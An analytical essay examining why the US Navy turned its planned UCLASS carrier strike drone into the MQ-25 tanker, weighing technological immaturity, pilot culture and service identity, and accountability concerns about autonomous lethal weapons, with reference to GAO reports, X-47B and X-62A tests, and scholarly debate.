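Data links were a weak point even without enemy interference. Pickup and Sullivan (2006) told the House in their GAO testimony, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, that a shortage of radio capacity limited how many drones the services could operate at once. The services had also built drones whose sensors could not switch to another frequency band.

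### What the Navy tested with the X-47B

The X-47B program cost more than $1.4 billion. U.S. Navy budget papers define its scope as developing a stealthily shaped aircraft and its control system, and validating both on land and aboard ship. The Navy also planned to study how the control system would connect to the displays used by the carrier's air traffic controllers and landing officers.

On July 10, 2013, an X-47B landed twice on the USS George H.W. Bush, about 70 miles (110 kilometers) off Virginia. On its third approach, the aircraft reported that one of its three navigation computers had failed. A human operator then told it to fly to a runway at Wallops Island, Virginia, according to *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013). In *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, the Naval Air Systems Command called the fault "a minor error" and considered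 the diversion a useful lesson. The Navy called off another attempt on July 15 because of a technical problem.

The diversion is evidence for both sides. The aircraft detected its own fault and reached a runway safely, as a well-designed aircraft should. But a person decided where it should go and sent the order over a data link, which an enemy could try to jam. The X-47B also failed on one of its three approaches that day, which was still some way short of the reliability a squadron needs.

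The Navy made the tests harder that November. Winds reached 28 to 36 knots (52 to 67 kilometers per hour), stronger than in July, and the testers varied the wind's direction relative to the ship. USNI News (2013) reported that they paid special attention to the air flowing around the carrier's island, the tall structure beside the runway. The ship's control tower could now also send the drone a digital message ordering it to abandon a landing, which only the landing officers and deck crew had been able to do before.

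A member of the deck crew steered the X-47B around the ship by remote control, using a controller worn on the arm. In August 2014 the Navy operated the drone from the USS Theodore Roosevelt alongside crewed F/A-18s. This was good evidence that the drone could share a deck with crewed aircraft, but it did not show that the drone could taxi autonomously.

In April 2015 an X-47B took on 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms) of fuel from a KC-707 tanker in flight, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015). This ability was more useful to a strike drone than to a tanker. Ehrhard and Work's Taiwan scenario relied on drones refueling twice on the way to the strait. Nine months later the Pentagon chose a tanker. The MQ-25 did not need the ability the Navy had demonstrated, because it would give fuel to other aircraft, and their pilots would do the delicate steering needed to connect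 with the hose.

The X-47B program did not cover weapons, combat sensors or operating under jamming. The aircraft also lacked working stealth. Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray* explains that the Navy asked for an outer shape that met stealth requirements, without the coatings and other expensive measures of an operational aircraft. That was reasonable for testing how a tailless aircraft handles near a ship, but it left the Navy with no direct evidence about whether its drone could survive over defended territory.

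### GAO's warnings, 2003 to 2015

The combat tasks had worried GAO since the early years of the Air Force's drone project. Its June 2003 report used the project's own ratings of 15 technologies and other characteristics that the aircraft would need. The Air Force and DARPA rated ten of them as medium risk, which meant a 30 to 70 percent chance of working as intended in the first operational aircraft. They rated the other five as high risk, with a chance below 30 percent:

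- operating autonomously and adapting to events
- advanced targeting and engagement
- combining the features that would help the aircraft survive
- maintaining its stealth
- writing large amounts of software at an affordable cost

By February 2003 the project had completed 55 of 160 planned demonstrations. Testers had finished most of the basic flight tests but had not begun the demonstrations involving mobile air defenses or groups of highly autonomous aircraft.

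These ratings described the state of the work in 2003 and did not mean it would fail. GAO considered the original goals difficult but manageable. The Air Force had first planned to begin full development in 2007, and on that schedule all 15 items would have reached low risk in time. Then the Pentagon made the start three years earlier, while the Air Force added electronic attack and longer range to the goals. To save time, the project put off the ability to attack mobile air defenses until a later version. It had no plans to test jamming equipment before full development, although officials were already worried about fitting the electronics, cooling and antennas into a stealthy aircraft.

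GAO did not assess the Navy's separate project, so its 2003 findings apply only indirectly to the carrier drone. But they show that officials gave up the hardest combat task under time pressure nearly a decade before the JROC moved the Navy drone's missions out of defended airspace. The joint program was supposed to restore the lost time, but the Pentagon ended it in 2006. GAO later recorded that the Pentagon had implemented neither of its 2003 recommendations, including one to match the drone's requirements to the available technology, money and time.

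Immature technology does not usually stop a weapons program. Pickup and Sullivan told the House that drone programs had often started too early, with unproven technology and unsettled requirements, and that many other major weapons programs had the same problems. GAO wrote in its September 2013 report on UCLASS that programs tend to enter development without enough demonstrated knowledge. The Pentagon evidently accepts considerable technical risk when it wants a weapon badly enough.

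The 2013 report also found serious risks in UCLASS itself, even though the Navy had by then given up on flying it in highly contested airspace. The drone depended on 22 other government systems, including a satellite-based landing system that was well behind schedule and new control software that the Navy was still writing and UCLASS would be the first to use. The Navy planned to integrate the aircraft, the ship and the control system itself, which it did not often do, and expected to need about 300 program office staff instead of 150. It estimated the cost through fiscal year 2020 at $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion but had planned only $3.2 billion in funding.

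Most of these problems had little to do with stealth or weapons. A tanker would also need control software, changes to the ship and a way to land on it. GAO's 2013 findings were therefore reason to expect trouble with any carrier drone, but they do not explain why the Pentagon preferred a tanker to an armed aircraft.

GAO's account of the December 2012 decision better supports the technology explanation. The JROC wanted an affordable, adaptable aircraft "within 3 to 6 years," so the Navy reduced its requirements to more affordable and feasible ones. A stealthy strike drone with unproven sensors and software would have been hard to deliver by then. But GAO attributed the reduction to the JROC's view that the earlier requirements were unaffordable, so the technology's immaturity probably mattered mainly because further development would have taken more time and money.

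By May 2015 the Navy knew even less of what it needed to know to build the strike drone. GAO warned that the companies' surveillance designs might not suit a strike mission, and recommended that the Navy plan new design reviews and more work on the technology if the Pentagon chose more demanding requirements. Even without that extra work, GAO expected the first usable aircraft no earlier than fiscal year 2022.

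The lack of a strike design was a real obstacle, but the Pentagon had partly created it by changing the mission in 2012. If the Navy had spent the following years working on one, it would have learned more about how to build a strike aircraft or found that it couldn't.

### The aircraft the Navy stopped flying

Paul Scharre, who studied military robotics at the Center for a New American Security, made a similar argument about the X-47B. In April 2015, a week after the refueling test, the Navy planned to send both aircraft to museums because it had completed its demonstration plan. In *Protect the X-47B to safeguard innovation*, Scharre (2015) replied that the plan was complete "only because the Navy has decided to call it quits." The aircraft had used 20 percent of their service life. He compared retiring them to the Wright brothers burning their airplane after its first flight.

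Scharre put the cost of the aircraft at $800 million, well below GAO's $1.4 billion for the whole program. He may have left out some of the work on ships and control systems. Either way, the Navy had already paid for two unusual aircraft that could have kept flying, and the CNAS commentary also urged it to continue testing them. The commentary described unmanned surveillance and strike aircraft as a way to keep carriers useful against enemies with long-range defenses.

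At a conference that year, Scharre said the US military was far from having vehicles that could operate entirely without human control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Future of Autonomy Isn't Autonomous*. He expected unmanned aircraft to complement crewed ones at first. He saw the technology's immaturity as a reason to keep experimenting, and said the services could find the right balance only by building something, trying it out, learning what it was good for and repeating the process.

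The Navy could answer that more X-47B flights would not have settled the most important questions. The X-47B had no stealth coatings, so flying it could not have tested how well a finished drone would avoid radar detection. Adding combat sensors or jamming equipment would have cost money after the Pentagon had cut its yearly request for UCLASS to about $135 million, a fifth of what it had planned. Testing and maintaining the only two X-47Bs would also have required engineers and time on test ranges.

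This answer is convincing about stealth but much less so about autonomy. The Navy could have used the remaining flying hours to practice with interrupted data links, test new software or learn how the drone fitted into a carrier's daily routine. Other aircraft could have carried some of the sensors and software for a strike mission before anyone built a stealthy airframe for them.

Removing the pilot also affects stealth less than it affects the other combat tasks. The Air Force had been flying a tailless stealth bomber, the B-2, for decades, and the Navy accepted the difficulty of making coatings last at sea for a crewed fighter, the F-35C. The strongest technical objection to the strike drone was therefore that nobody had shown how it would find targets and act on its own once out of contact.

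### What AI pilots have done since

Software for air combat has advanced a lot since 2016, mostly in aircraft with pilots aboard to supervise it. In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying AI agents, programs that control an aircraft without continuous instructions from a person. They used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. The agents relied on machine learning, so they had learned to fly through training instead of following only rules written by a programmer.

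Learned behavior can be hard to predict, which is a serious drawback in software that could crash an aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that earlier test programs had kept machine learning out of flight controls because of the risk. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI at any time. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulation results. These differences were a reason to test in the air, since a program that flies well in a simulator may have learned behavior that does not suit a real aircraft.

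Through September 2023, the team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to attacks, including head-on passes against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 meters) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,930 kilometers per hour), presumably their combined speed. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights (close-range air battles). According to Kohler, the team went from installing the first agents to fighting a human pilot in less than a year.

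Officials would not say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot (Defense News, 2024), so nobody outside the program knows how well it fought. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the program for DARPA, told reporters that the aim was to show that the AI agents could be tested safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024). The trials are therefore better evidence of safe testing than of skill in battle. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft as the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (885 kilometers per hour) (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His flight was a public display of confidence that added little technical evidence.

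The dogfights also left out most of what makes a strike mission hard. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper about training AI agents for air combat, the X-62A had not yet used real combat sensors, flown in contested environments, faced uncooperative opponents or attempted anything other than air-to-air missions. The X-47B program had left much the same gaps a decade earlier.

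Testers began to fill some of these gaps in 2026. In February, a Lockheed Martin AI agent flew the X-62A in missile-evasion tests (Stickney, *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*), presumably against simulated missiles. In April, the Test Pilot School ran a program called HAVE HEAT, which Kohler describes as AI control that runs directly from a sensor to the aircraft (*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The X-62A carried a pod that finds other aircraft by their heat, and the AI used live data from the pod to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In each intercept, the X-62A flew into position against a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

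HAVE HEAT is the closest of these trials to the task of finding a moving target. Hunting missile launchers is still much harder, because a jet's heat stands out against the sky, while crews can hide a launcher under trees or park it among trucks.

The technology has also spread beyond a single test aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to test several agents together on a group of these jets in combat beyond visual range, and expects the results to help unmanned aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in modern war.

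If designers of military AI still had such questions in 2026, officials had good reason in 2012 and 2016 to doubt that a drone could hunt mobile targets by itself. But a drone that attacked fixed targets would not have needed to win a dogfight, and the X-62A program's quick progress suggests that steady testing might have brought answers sooner. The technology's immaturity is a better explanation for the Navy's decision not to buy a strike drone in 2016 than for its decision to stop testing one.

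### If technology was the obstacle

If the technology explanation is right, armed drones should return in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest missions. The first ones should attack targets a person has already chosen, or fly close enough to crewed aircraft to use short data links that are harder to jam. Drones that search for mobile targets deep in enemy territory should come last. Services in other countries should follow roughly the same order, whatever their budgets or attitudes toward pilots, because they face the same engineering problems.

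The MQ-25 should have had a fairly smooth development, since it relies mainly on tasks the X-47B had already performed. Long delays would suggest that even carrier operations were less mature than the 2013 landings made them look. If the tanker program started smoothly, the Navy would face more pressure to explain what it was doing about the remaining tasks. If readiness was the main concern, the Navy should have kept funding work on sensors, weapons and jam-resistant links, and returned to an armed carrier drone as that work succeeded. Other obstacles are more likely to explain the shift to a tanker if the Navy neglected that work, or if it still had no plans for an armed drone after others had solved the technical problems.

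## The case that pilots and service identity blocked it

Some critics believe the Navy stopped testing its strike drone because success would have threatened the piloted jets at the center of naval aviation. They argue that services led by aviators steer drones toward helping crewed aircraft or doing work pilots dislike, and resist drones that could take over the missions on which pilots build their careers.

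The tanker fits this claim well, since the Navy wanted it to take over the chore of refueling and free Super Hornets for combat. A stealthy strike drone would have done the Super Hornets' most valued work. Under this claim, pilots could have opposed such a drone in good faith. An officer who has flown fighters for twenty years may sincerely believe that combat needs a person in the cockpit, and may then find a drone's costs and risks more alarming than another jet's.

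### What pilots stood to lose

One of the best arguments for a carrier drone also gave pilots a reason to fear it. Robert Martinage, a former senior Navy official, wrote in 2014 that the Navy could buy about half as many carrier drones as crewed aircraft and fly them less than half as often, because it would have no pilots to train. *Innovation Lost* (Turner and Wickert 2016), a paper for a Pentagon staff college, quotes this as a selling point. For pilots, the same savings would mean fewer aircraft, fewer flying hours and probably fewer squadrons to command.

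In the mid-2000s, some Air National Guard units began to give up fighters and transports for drones, and from 2010 the Air Force trained more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined. Both claims come from *Culture and Drones*, a commentary in Inside Unmanned Systems by a former consultant on Boeing's UCLASS design. The consultant was "convinced" that naval aviators had seen this shift and chose a tanker to avoid the same fate. The Air Force's experience makes that fear plausible, but the commentary cites no document or witness from inside the Navy.

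Pilots could also lose standing. A 2022 article in Proceedings, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, compares them with the officers who commanded sailing ships. Steam engines made those officers' skills less important and gave more influence to the engineers below decks. In 1869, a board the sailing officers controlled condemned the steamship Wampanoag and her sister ships as "scarcely more than naval trash." The Wampanoag had handled well in bad weather and just set a world speed record of 16 knots (30 kilometers per hour). The Navy did not begin building an all-steam fleet until 1883, years after its rivals.

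The same article describes a drone that failed because nobody wanted responsibility for it. In the 1960s, the Navy flew an unmanned helicopter called DASH from its destroyers to hunt submarines. Pilots avoided it, so ships' officers operated it as a side duty, often with little training and only for a few months at a time. When crewed helicopters improved, neither group defended DASH, and Congress stopped funding it. The better helicopters may have been reason enough to end the program, but DASH still shows how pilots can hurt a drone's chances without campaigning against it.

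### Who shaped the requirements

The most direct allegation about UCLASS appeared in *UCLASS Requirements Shifted To Preserve Navy's Next Generation Fighter* (USNI News, 2014). Anonymous sources in industry, the Pentagon and the Navy said the service had cut the drone's stealth and striking power largely to protect F/A-XX, a crewed successor to the Super Hornet. They described "bureaucratic and cultural resistance" to unmanned aircraft on carriers, and a conflict between aviation traditionalists and people who wanted drones to do more of the attacking. Some of the sources may have worked for companies that hoped to sell the Navy a more capable drone.

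Monte Turner and Air Force officer Douglas Wickert reached a similar conclusion by elimination. They considered three reasons an innovation might fail: the technology does not work, nobody has funded a path from research to regular use, or the organization prefers the status quo. They ruled out the first because the Navy had spent more than $1 billion on demonstrations, and the second because Congress and the JROC had backed the strike drone. That left bureaucratic resistance. They point out that the 2012 change cut the planned weapons load from about 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms) to 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms).

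Turner and Wickert draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that organizations readily accept inventions that help them do their existing work and resist those that change it. Before the Second World War, most navies that bought airplanes used them as scouts for battleships. The real innovation came when navies massed aircraft on carriers and sent the carriers out to fight. Turner and Wickert see the tanker drone as a similar half-measure, since it uses a new kind of aircraft to support the existing kind.

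Those who blame pilots and service identity rule out other explanations too quickly. The X-47B flights did not test combat tasks, so the technology was less mature than they assumed. They also acknowledge that the Navy worried about the price. To stay under the cost cap, the Navy would have needed an aircraft about as stealthy as crewed jets but much cheaper. An organization with no attachment to pilots might have hesitated for the same reasons.

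There is better evidence that the strike drone lacked a strong advocate in the Navy. According to Grant's *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (2020), the idea of a naval version came from DARPA, which proposed it to the Navy's top officer in 1999, a year after a Navy plan projected no serious fielding of drones before 2015. In 2007 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank that later published Ehrhard and Work's study, warned of the service's "historical ambivalence" about unmanned aircraft. The thesis *Innovation from the Sea* (2019) blames weak advocacy and discord among the Navy's communities, and concludes that the biggest obstacle to naval drones "has been the Navy itself." A program without a strong advocate is easy to cut when money runs short, even if few people oppose it.

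### Who gets promoted

Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, offers one reason such advocates are scarce. He argues that armed forces seldom adopt a new way of fighting until officers who practice it can reach the top, so change comes only as fast as those officers are promoted. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Spinetta, an F-15 pilot who had also held a drone command, applied this idea to the Air Force. In *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013), he found that drone pilots had poor prospects of becoming generals.

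| Measure, about 2012–2013 | Drone pilots | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Wings they could expect to command | 1 | 26 for fighter pilots |
| Promotion rate to major | 78 percent, down from 96 percent within five years | 91 to 96 percent in other fields |
| Selection rate for mid-career and senior military schools | 4 percent | 12 percent for F-16 pilots, 17 percent for F-15 pilots |

The first row matters most for Rosen's theory because every Air Force chief of staff in the previous fifty years had commanded a wing, a large unit usually made up of several squadrons. The Air Force packed eight drone squadrons into a single wing in Nevada, while a fighter wing normally had two or three squadrons. It placed other drone squadrons in wings led by fighter, bomber or special operations pilots. Even in the Nevada wing, every commander had been a fighter pilot.

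The eligibility rules also favored pilots of crewed aircraft. To command a fighter wing, an officer needed at least 50 hours in fighters during the previous seven years. Officers who had been flying only training aircraft could get around this rule, but drone pilots could not. The board that chose commanders in 2012 had categories for fighters, bombers, transports and radar planes, but none for drones.

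These published rules and numbers are stronger evidence than anonymous remarks about culture, but they do not prove that anyone meant to hold drone crews back. The Air Force had expanded its drone force in a hurry, partly with medically disqualified pilots and people who had not volunteered, so weaker records could explain some of the gap in promotions. The wing in Nevada also began as a way to send drones to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly.

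The gap has since narrowed. According to notes in a 2019 study of the Predator by Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force began choosing a second main base for drones in 2016, which would open another wing command. The notes also cite a February 2019 GAO report that found higher promotion rates for drone pilots. Spinetta's figures therefore describe the years when the Pentagon was deciding what UCLASS should be, not the Air Force today.

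There is less evidence about careers in the Navy. In *Winged Luddites*, Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch (2022) accused naval aviation's leaders of "deliberate incrementalism," meaning that they limited what drones could do and delayed them with long studies. Two of the three served in Super Hornets, so they were criticizing their own community. They reported that aviators made up 26 percent of the Navy's admirals in 2015 and led five of its nine carrier strike groups when they wrote. The 26 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all naval officers were aviators.

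In a more revealing study of their own air wing, Spataro and colleagues found that 30 of its leaders, nearly 52 percent, had graduated from the Navy's fighter weapons school or its test pilot school, compared with 19.9 percent of all naval aviators. The Navy evidently promotes people who excel at flying and fighting in a cockpit, and they go on to train the next generation. That is sensible for a fighter squadron, but it also means that few people with a professional stake in drones reach the level where officers debate what to buy. The study covered only one air wing, however, and did not measure what its leaders thought of drones.

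The Navy has not given its tanker drone such a constituency either. According to the Proceedings article, the Navy began training warrant officers, technical specialists who rank below even the most junior pilots, to operate the MQ-25. In the 1960s, the Navy barred flight officers, who sit behind the pilot and run the sensors and weapons, from commanding squadrons because they did not control the aircraft. If it treats MQ-25 operators the same way, few of them will become admirals.

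### How the Air Force overcame some resistance

Spinetta thought the intercontinental ballistic missile, an earlier unmanned weapon, showed how a service run by pilots could change. In the 1950s, General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers, doubted the service's first such missile. He said these missiles would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field," yet he ranked them last among his command's funding priorities, which would have kept the Air Force from gaining that experience.

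General Thomas White, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, overruled him in 1954 and made the missile the top research priority. White was a pilot, but he had spent much of his career as a military attaché and had depended little on the bomber force for his advancement. As chief of staff, he created a separate career field for missile crews and sent back a promotion list with too many bomber pilots. By 1964 missile officers had six wings of their own.

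LeMay's position resembles the early retirement of the X-47Bs, which Scharre criticized. People who say a technology needs more testing are less convincing when they decline to test it. The comparison is limited because the Navy could spend its drone money on UCLASS instead, and nobody has published a record of an admiral arguing against the X-47B as LeMay did against missiles.

Lee studied how the Air Force adopted the Predator, a slow surveillance drone that it later armed. She concludes that competing cultural norms within the service explain its "uneven and halting approach." She writes in her notes that by 1970 the leaders of its fighter command were highly sensitive to casualties, which was a reason to use drones. But the Air Force flew fewer drones after the fighter command took them over from the bomber command, although the end of the war in Vietnam would also have reduced the need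 for them. In the 2000s, Congress routinely gave the Air Force more money for Predators than it had requested.

Many studies treat culture as a background that gives events their meaning. Lee insists that researchers can treat culture as a cause and still meet the ordinary standards of social science, which require claims that evidence could contradict. The cultural explanation for UCLASS has to meet those standards, because a critic can read almost any decision by a pilot as proof of bias.

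### Beliefs about war

The most ambitious version of the cultural explanation is in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald. They ask why the United States came to own so many remotely piloted aircraft and comparatively few missiles, mines and cheap drones. They study more than a century of unmanned weapons through military doctrine, historical records and interviews with senior officials, including Robert Work. They use process tracing, which means following an idea step by step from the people who first held it to the budgets that funded it.

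They argue that two beliefs shaped these choices alongside service identity. The first is that new technology brings sudden revolutions in warfare, and that whoever adopts it first will win. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office that studied long-term competition, spread this idea by cultivating officers and scholars who later gained influence, including Work. The second is that Americans will not support a war that kills many of their troops. Officers who had served in Vietnam still held this belief when they reached senior posts, and it made unmanned weapons attractive.

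Schneider and Macdonald give the most weight to service identity, meaning a service's idea of what it is for and how it should fight. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2025, Schneider called it the "number one reason" why the military buys some technologies and not others. Macdonald said the Navy's identity was the hardest to change and that UCLASS had lacked a champion inside the service. Schneider added that the Navy's aviators, surface officers and submariners compete mainly with one another, so pressure from the other services has less effect on them.

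At the event, Michael Horowitz asked why the fear of casualties hadn't overcome service identity. A strike drone would have spared pilots the most dangerous mission flown from a carrier. Schneider replied that beliefs interact, and that war makes a service more willing to change its habits. The Air Force was supporting troops on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the Navy spent much of the same period patrolling and deterring rivals, so it had less reason to experiment.

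Schneider, a former Air Force officer married to a fighter pilot, also said that fighter pilots "got a bad rap" even though they had bought most of the unmanned aircraft of the previous thirty years. She thought the Air Force's real weakness was its preference for drones that imitate fighters.

Reviewers have questioned how much of this the book establishes. Wes Hutto, writing for the Air Force's Air University, found the causal process "somewhat ambiguous" and was not persuaded that individual champions drove the outcome. In his reading, wars accounted for much of it, and technologies that did not suit the war being fought stagnated. Carl Rhodes, a former RAND researcher who reviewed the book for the Australian Army, wanted more discussion of operational demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place longer than any crew could. Robert Coventry (2026), in the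 CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, objected that the book barely covers the CIA, which pioneered the Predator and had no community of fighter pilots to protect.

The most damaging criticism for the carrier drone example is the one about demand. From 2001 to 2016, American forces needed long surveillance over places without air defenses, and the Air Force could usually provide it from land bases. Nobody was attacking American carriers with long-range missiles. The Navy might have put off a stealthy drone because its wars did not require one, whatever its pilots felt.

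### Objections and replies

The cultural explanation fits poorly with the backgrounds of the people who made the decisions. Work, the civilian who chose the tanker, was a former Marine artillery officer and had argued publicly for an unmanned combat aircraft on carriers. None of the admirals who led the Navy from late 2007 to early 2016 was an aviator. Gary Roughead came from surface ships, and Jonathan Greenert and John Richardson came from submarines.

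At times, Pentagon leaders rather than the Navy held the program back. USNI News' *Pentagon Altered UCLASS Requirements for Counterterrorism Mission* (2013) reported that they had turned the Navy's plan for a long-range strike drone into a less capable aircraft for hunting terrorists. In 2014 the Navy was ready to ask companies for final bids, but according to Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS* (2014), Work held up the request while he studied the requirements. Rear Admiral Winter said the first version would be in the fleet by 2021 with "a basic capability with a sensor package," and that the Navy would spend four years learning how best to use and improve it (Breaking Defense's *Art of the Possible*, 2014). Winter's plan may have been too modest, but it would have put a drone on carriers years before the MQ-25.

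Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that the people who prepare the options have more influence than the official who approves one. Robert Work relied on advice from officers and officials, and by then he had no strike design to compare with the F-35C. Turner and Wickert write that the Navy itself sought the weaker requirements in 2012. Admiral Winnefeld, who headed the JROC when it approved them, was a former fighter pilot. Aviators may therefore have influenced the outcome, but this evidence doesn't show that their advice was biased.

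The sponsor of the UCLASS requirements was the Navy's information directorate, which handled intelligence and communications, not the air warfare staff, which looks after fighters. This is another difficulty for the case that pilots blocked the program, because an intelligence office has its own reasons to want a drone that stays up for a long time and carries good sensors. The change from strike to surveillance may reflect that office's interests more than the pilots'.

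Those who blame service culture can reply that the choice of sponsor was itself a cultural decision, because it treated the drone as a flying sensor from the start. Spinetta found a similar distinction in the Air Force budget, which listed fighters and bombers under "combat aircraft" and drones under "other aircraft." In 2013 Rear Admiral Manazir, the director of the air warfare staff, also described a large UCLASS that could refuel fighters and extend their range. His remark shows that a senior aviator liked the idea of a tanker more than two years before Work chose one, but not that his preference determined the choice.

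The broadest evidence against culture as the main cause comes from a dissertation by Robert Grant, an Air Force officer who compared ten Air Force and Navy drone programs from 1991 to 2015. He found that the services generally adopted a drone when it solved a pressing military problem and had steady funding. Within the Air Force, culture affected "the speed and quality of adoption" more than whether adoption happened. Two fighter pilots who became chiefs of staff, Ronald Fogleman and John Jumper, had fought for the Predator. Grant also notes that the Navy pursued an advanced combat drone long after the Air Force had stopped, which counts against the view that the Navy was the more resistant service.

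But Grant did find signs of favoritism. Improvements that protected pilots in their cockpits generally got money ahead of drones, even though drones protect pilots by keeping them on the ground. Fogleman and Jumper's support for the Predator is also compatible with the narrower claim about jobs, because the drone was first used for long surveillance flights that no fighter pilot wanted to make.

Motives are hard to document. Turner and Wickert concede that cultural influences "have not seen much exposure in the public debate." Few officers would write in a memorandum that they opposed a drone to save their squadron, so the lack of such a memorandum doesn't rule out that motive, but it isn't evidence for it either. Comparing groups is more useful. In the Navy, surface officers took up drones early, flying the small Pioneer from the battleship Iowa in 1986. The Army and the Air Force used almost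 identical drones in different ways, as an article in War on the Rocks pointed out, so something other than the hardware influenced them. Need surely explains part of the difference, because a battleship had to see where its shells fell and the Army wanted drones for its own troops.

The cultural explanation is strongest on why nobody with power inside the Navy fought for a strike drone and why the service let its test aircraft go. It is weaker on the timing. Naval aviators had the same careers to protect in June 2011, when the JROC approved a strike drone, and in December 2012, when it gave one up, but the budget had changed in between.

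### Which drones pilots should accept

If pilots' interests explain the choice of a tanker, armed drones should return first as assistants to crewed fighters. In 2016, Manazir described one pilot in an F-35 directing three drones across a front of 100 miles (160 kilometers). Spataro and colleagues saw why this arrangement would appeal to aviators, since a drone that needs a fighter nearby cannot replace it. But they cited studies in which groups of autonomous drones stayed effective after losing up to 90 percent of their communications, and concluded that the Navy might not need a new crewed fighter to control them.

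Both the technology and culture explanations predict that drones will begin close to crewed aircraft, so the arrival of armed wingmen will not show which is right. Later decisions should be more informative. If technology was the obstacle, the services should let drones operate farther from pilots as their software improves. Continuing to require a pilot nearby would suggest that culture was the obstacle, as would a Navy with more money buying another crewed fighter before an independent strike drone.

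The cultural explanation also predicts that, among organizations facing similar threats, strike drones will advance sooner where pilots have less say over budgets, or where a war or a determined outsider forces adoption. Resistance should fade if drone operators begin to command squadrons and become admirals. The clearest evidence against the explanation would be a service led by aviators that chose, without outside pressure, to replace a fighter squadron with drones that attack on their own.

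## The case that accountability worries held it back

The last of the four explanations is that officials preferred an aircraft that would never make them answer for a mistaken attack. A tanker drone that goes wrong may crash or damage the carrier, but a strike drone may kill people nobody meant to attack. A commander, a military lawyer or the Secretary of Defense then has to explain who made the decision.

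The worry about accountability applies most directly to the drone the Navy wanted in 2011. If jamming cut that drone off from its controllers while it was hunting a mobile missile launcher, it would have to return with its bombs or rely on its software to decide which vehicle to hit. Returning would make it useless against the targets that justified its high price, but if the software decided, an officer on a distant ship would be accountable for an attack that no person chose.

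In December 2012 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council moved the drone's missions to undefended airspace, where the link stays up and someone can study the drone's pictures before it fires. The tanker's approved requirements did not call for weapons. Accountability worries would explain well why officials first gave up attacks made out of contact with a controller, and then attacks in general.

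The timing is also suggestive. On November 21, 2012, four weeks before the council changed UCLASS, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter signed it as deputy secretary and was Secretary of Defense when the department chose the tanker. Robert Work, who made that choice, told a Washington Post forum in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except where events move too fast for people, as in cyber defense. Both men evidently cared about the issue, but it is harder to show that it affected their decisions on UCLASS.

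### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the worry about accountability its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by its own AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A court could try a human pilot for this, and Sparrow asked whom it could try when the aircraft had no pilot.

Sparrow began from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned the military about the system's limits, and they cannot predict everything a machine will do once it learns from experience. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not choose its target, and Sparrow thought it unfair to blame an officer for a choice the officer could neither foresee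 nor control. The machine cannot suffer, so nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow found no one who could fairly be held responsible, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compared the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. His argument covers only some of the drones that fly themselves, because responsibility becomes harder to assign only as the machine's choice of target becomes harder to predict. A commander who chooses a building and fires a missile at it is responsible for the attack even though software steers the missile.

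Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that armies already share responsibility between soldiers who act on their own judgment and commanders who set the limits. An officer who sends a machine into a crowded town, knowing that it confuses trucks with launchers, is to blame for sending it there. This argument works well when someone was careless, but less well when everyone followed the rules and the machine still killed the wrong people.

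Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed that harder case in 2016. They argued that governments could set a standard for how often a weapon may fail, just as regulators decide how much risk of a bridge collapsing is tolerable. In their view, if a weapon fails more often than the standard allows, its makers or the officials who approved it are at fault. Failures within the standard are judged by whether the risk was fair to the people who bore it, and a weapon that endangers civilians less than human soldiers do could pass that test. This disputes Sparrow's premise, because Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some deaths that look wrongful.

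If these replies are right, institutions can close the gap as long as someone agrees in advance to take responsibility for the weapon. A Pentagon official might accept that argument and still not want to take the responsibility.

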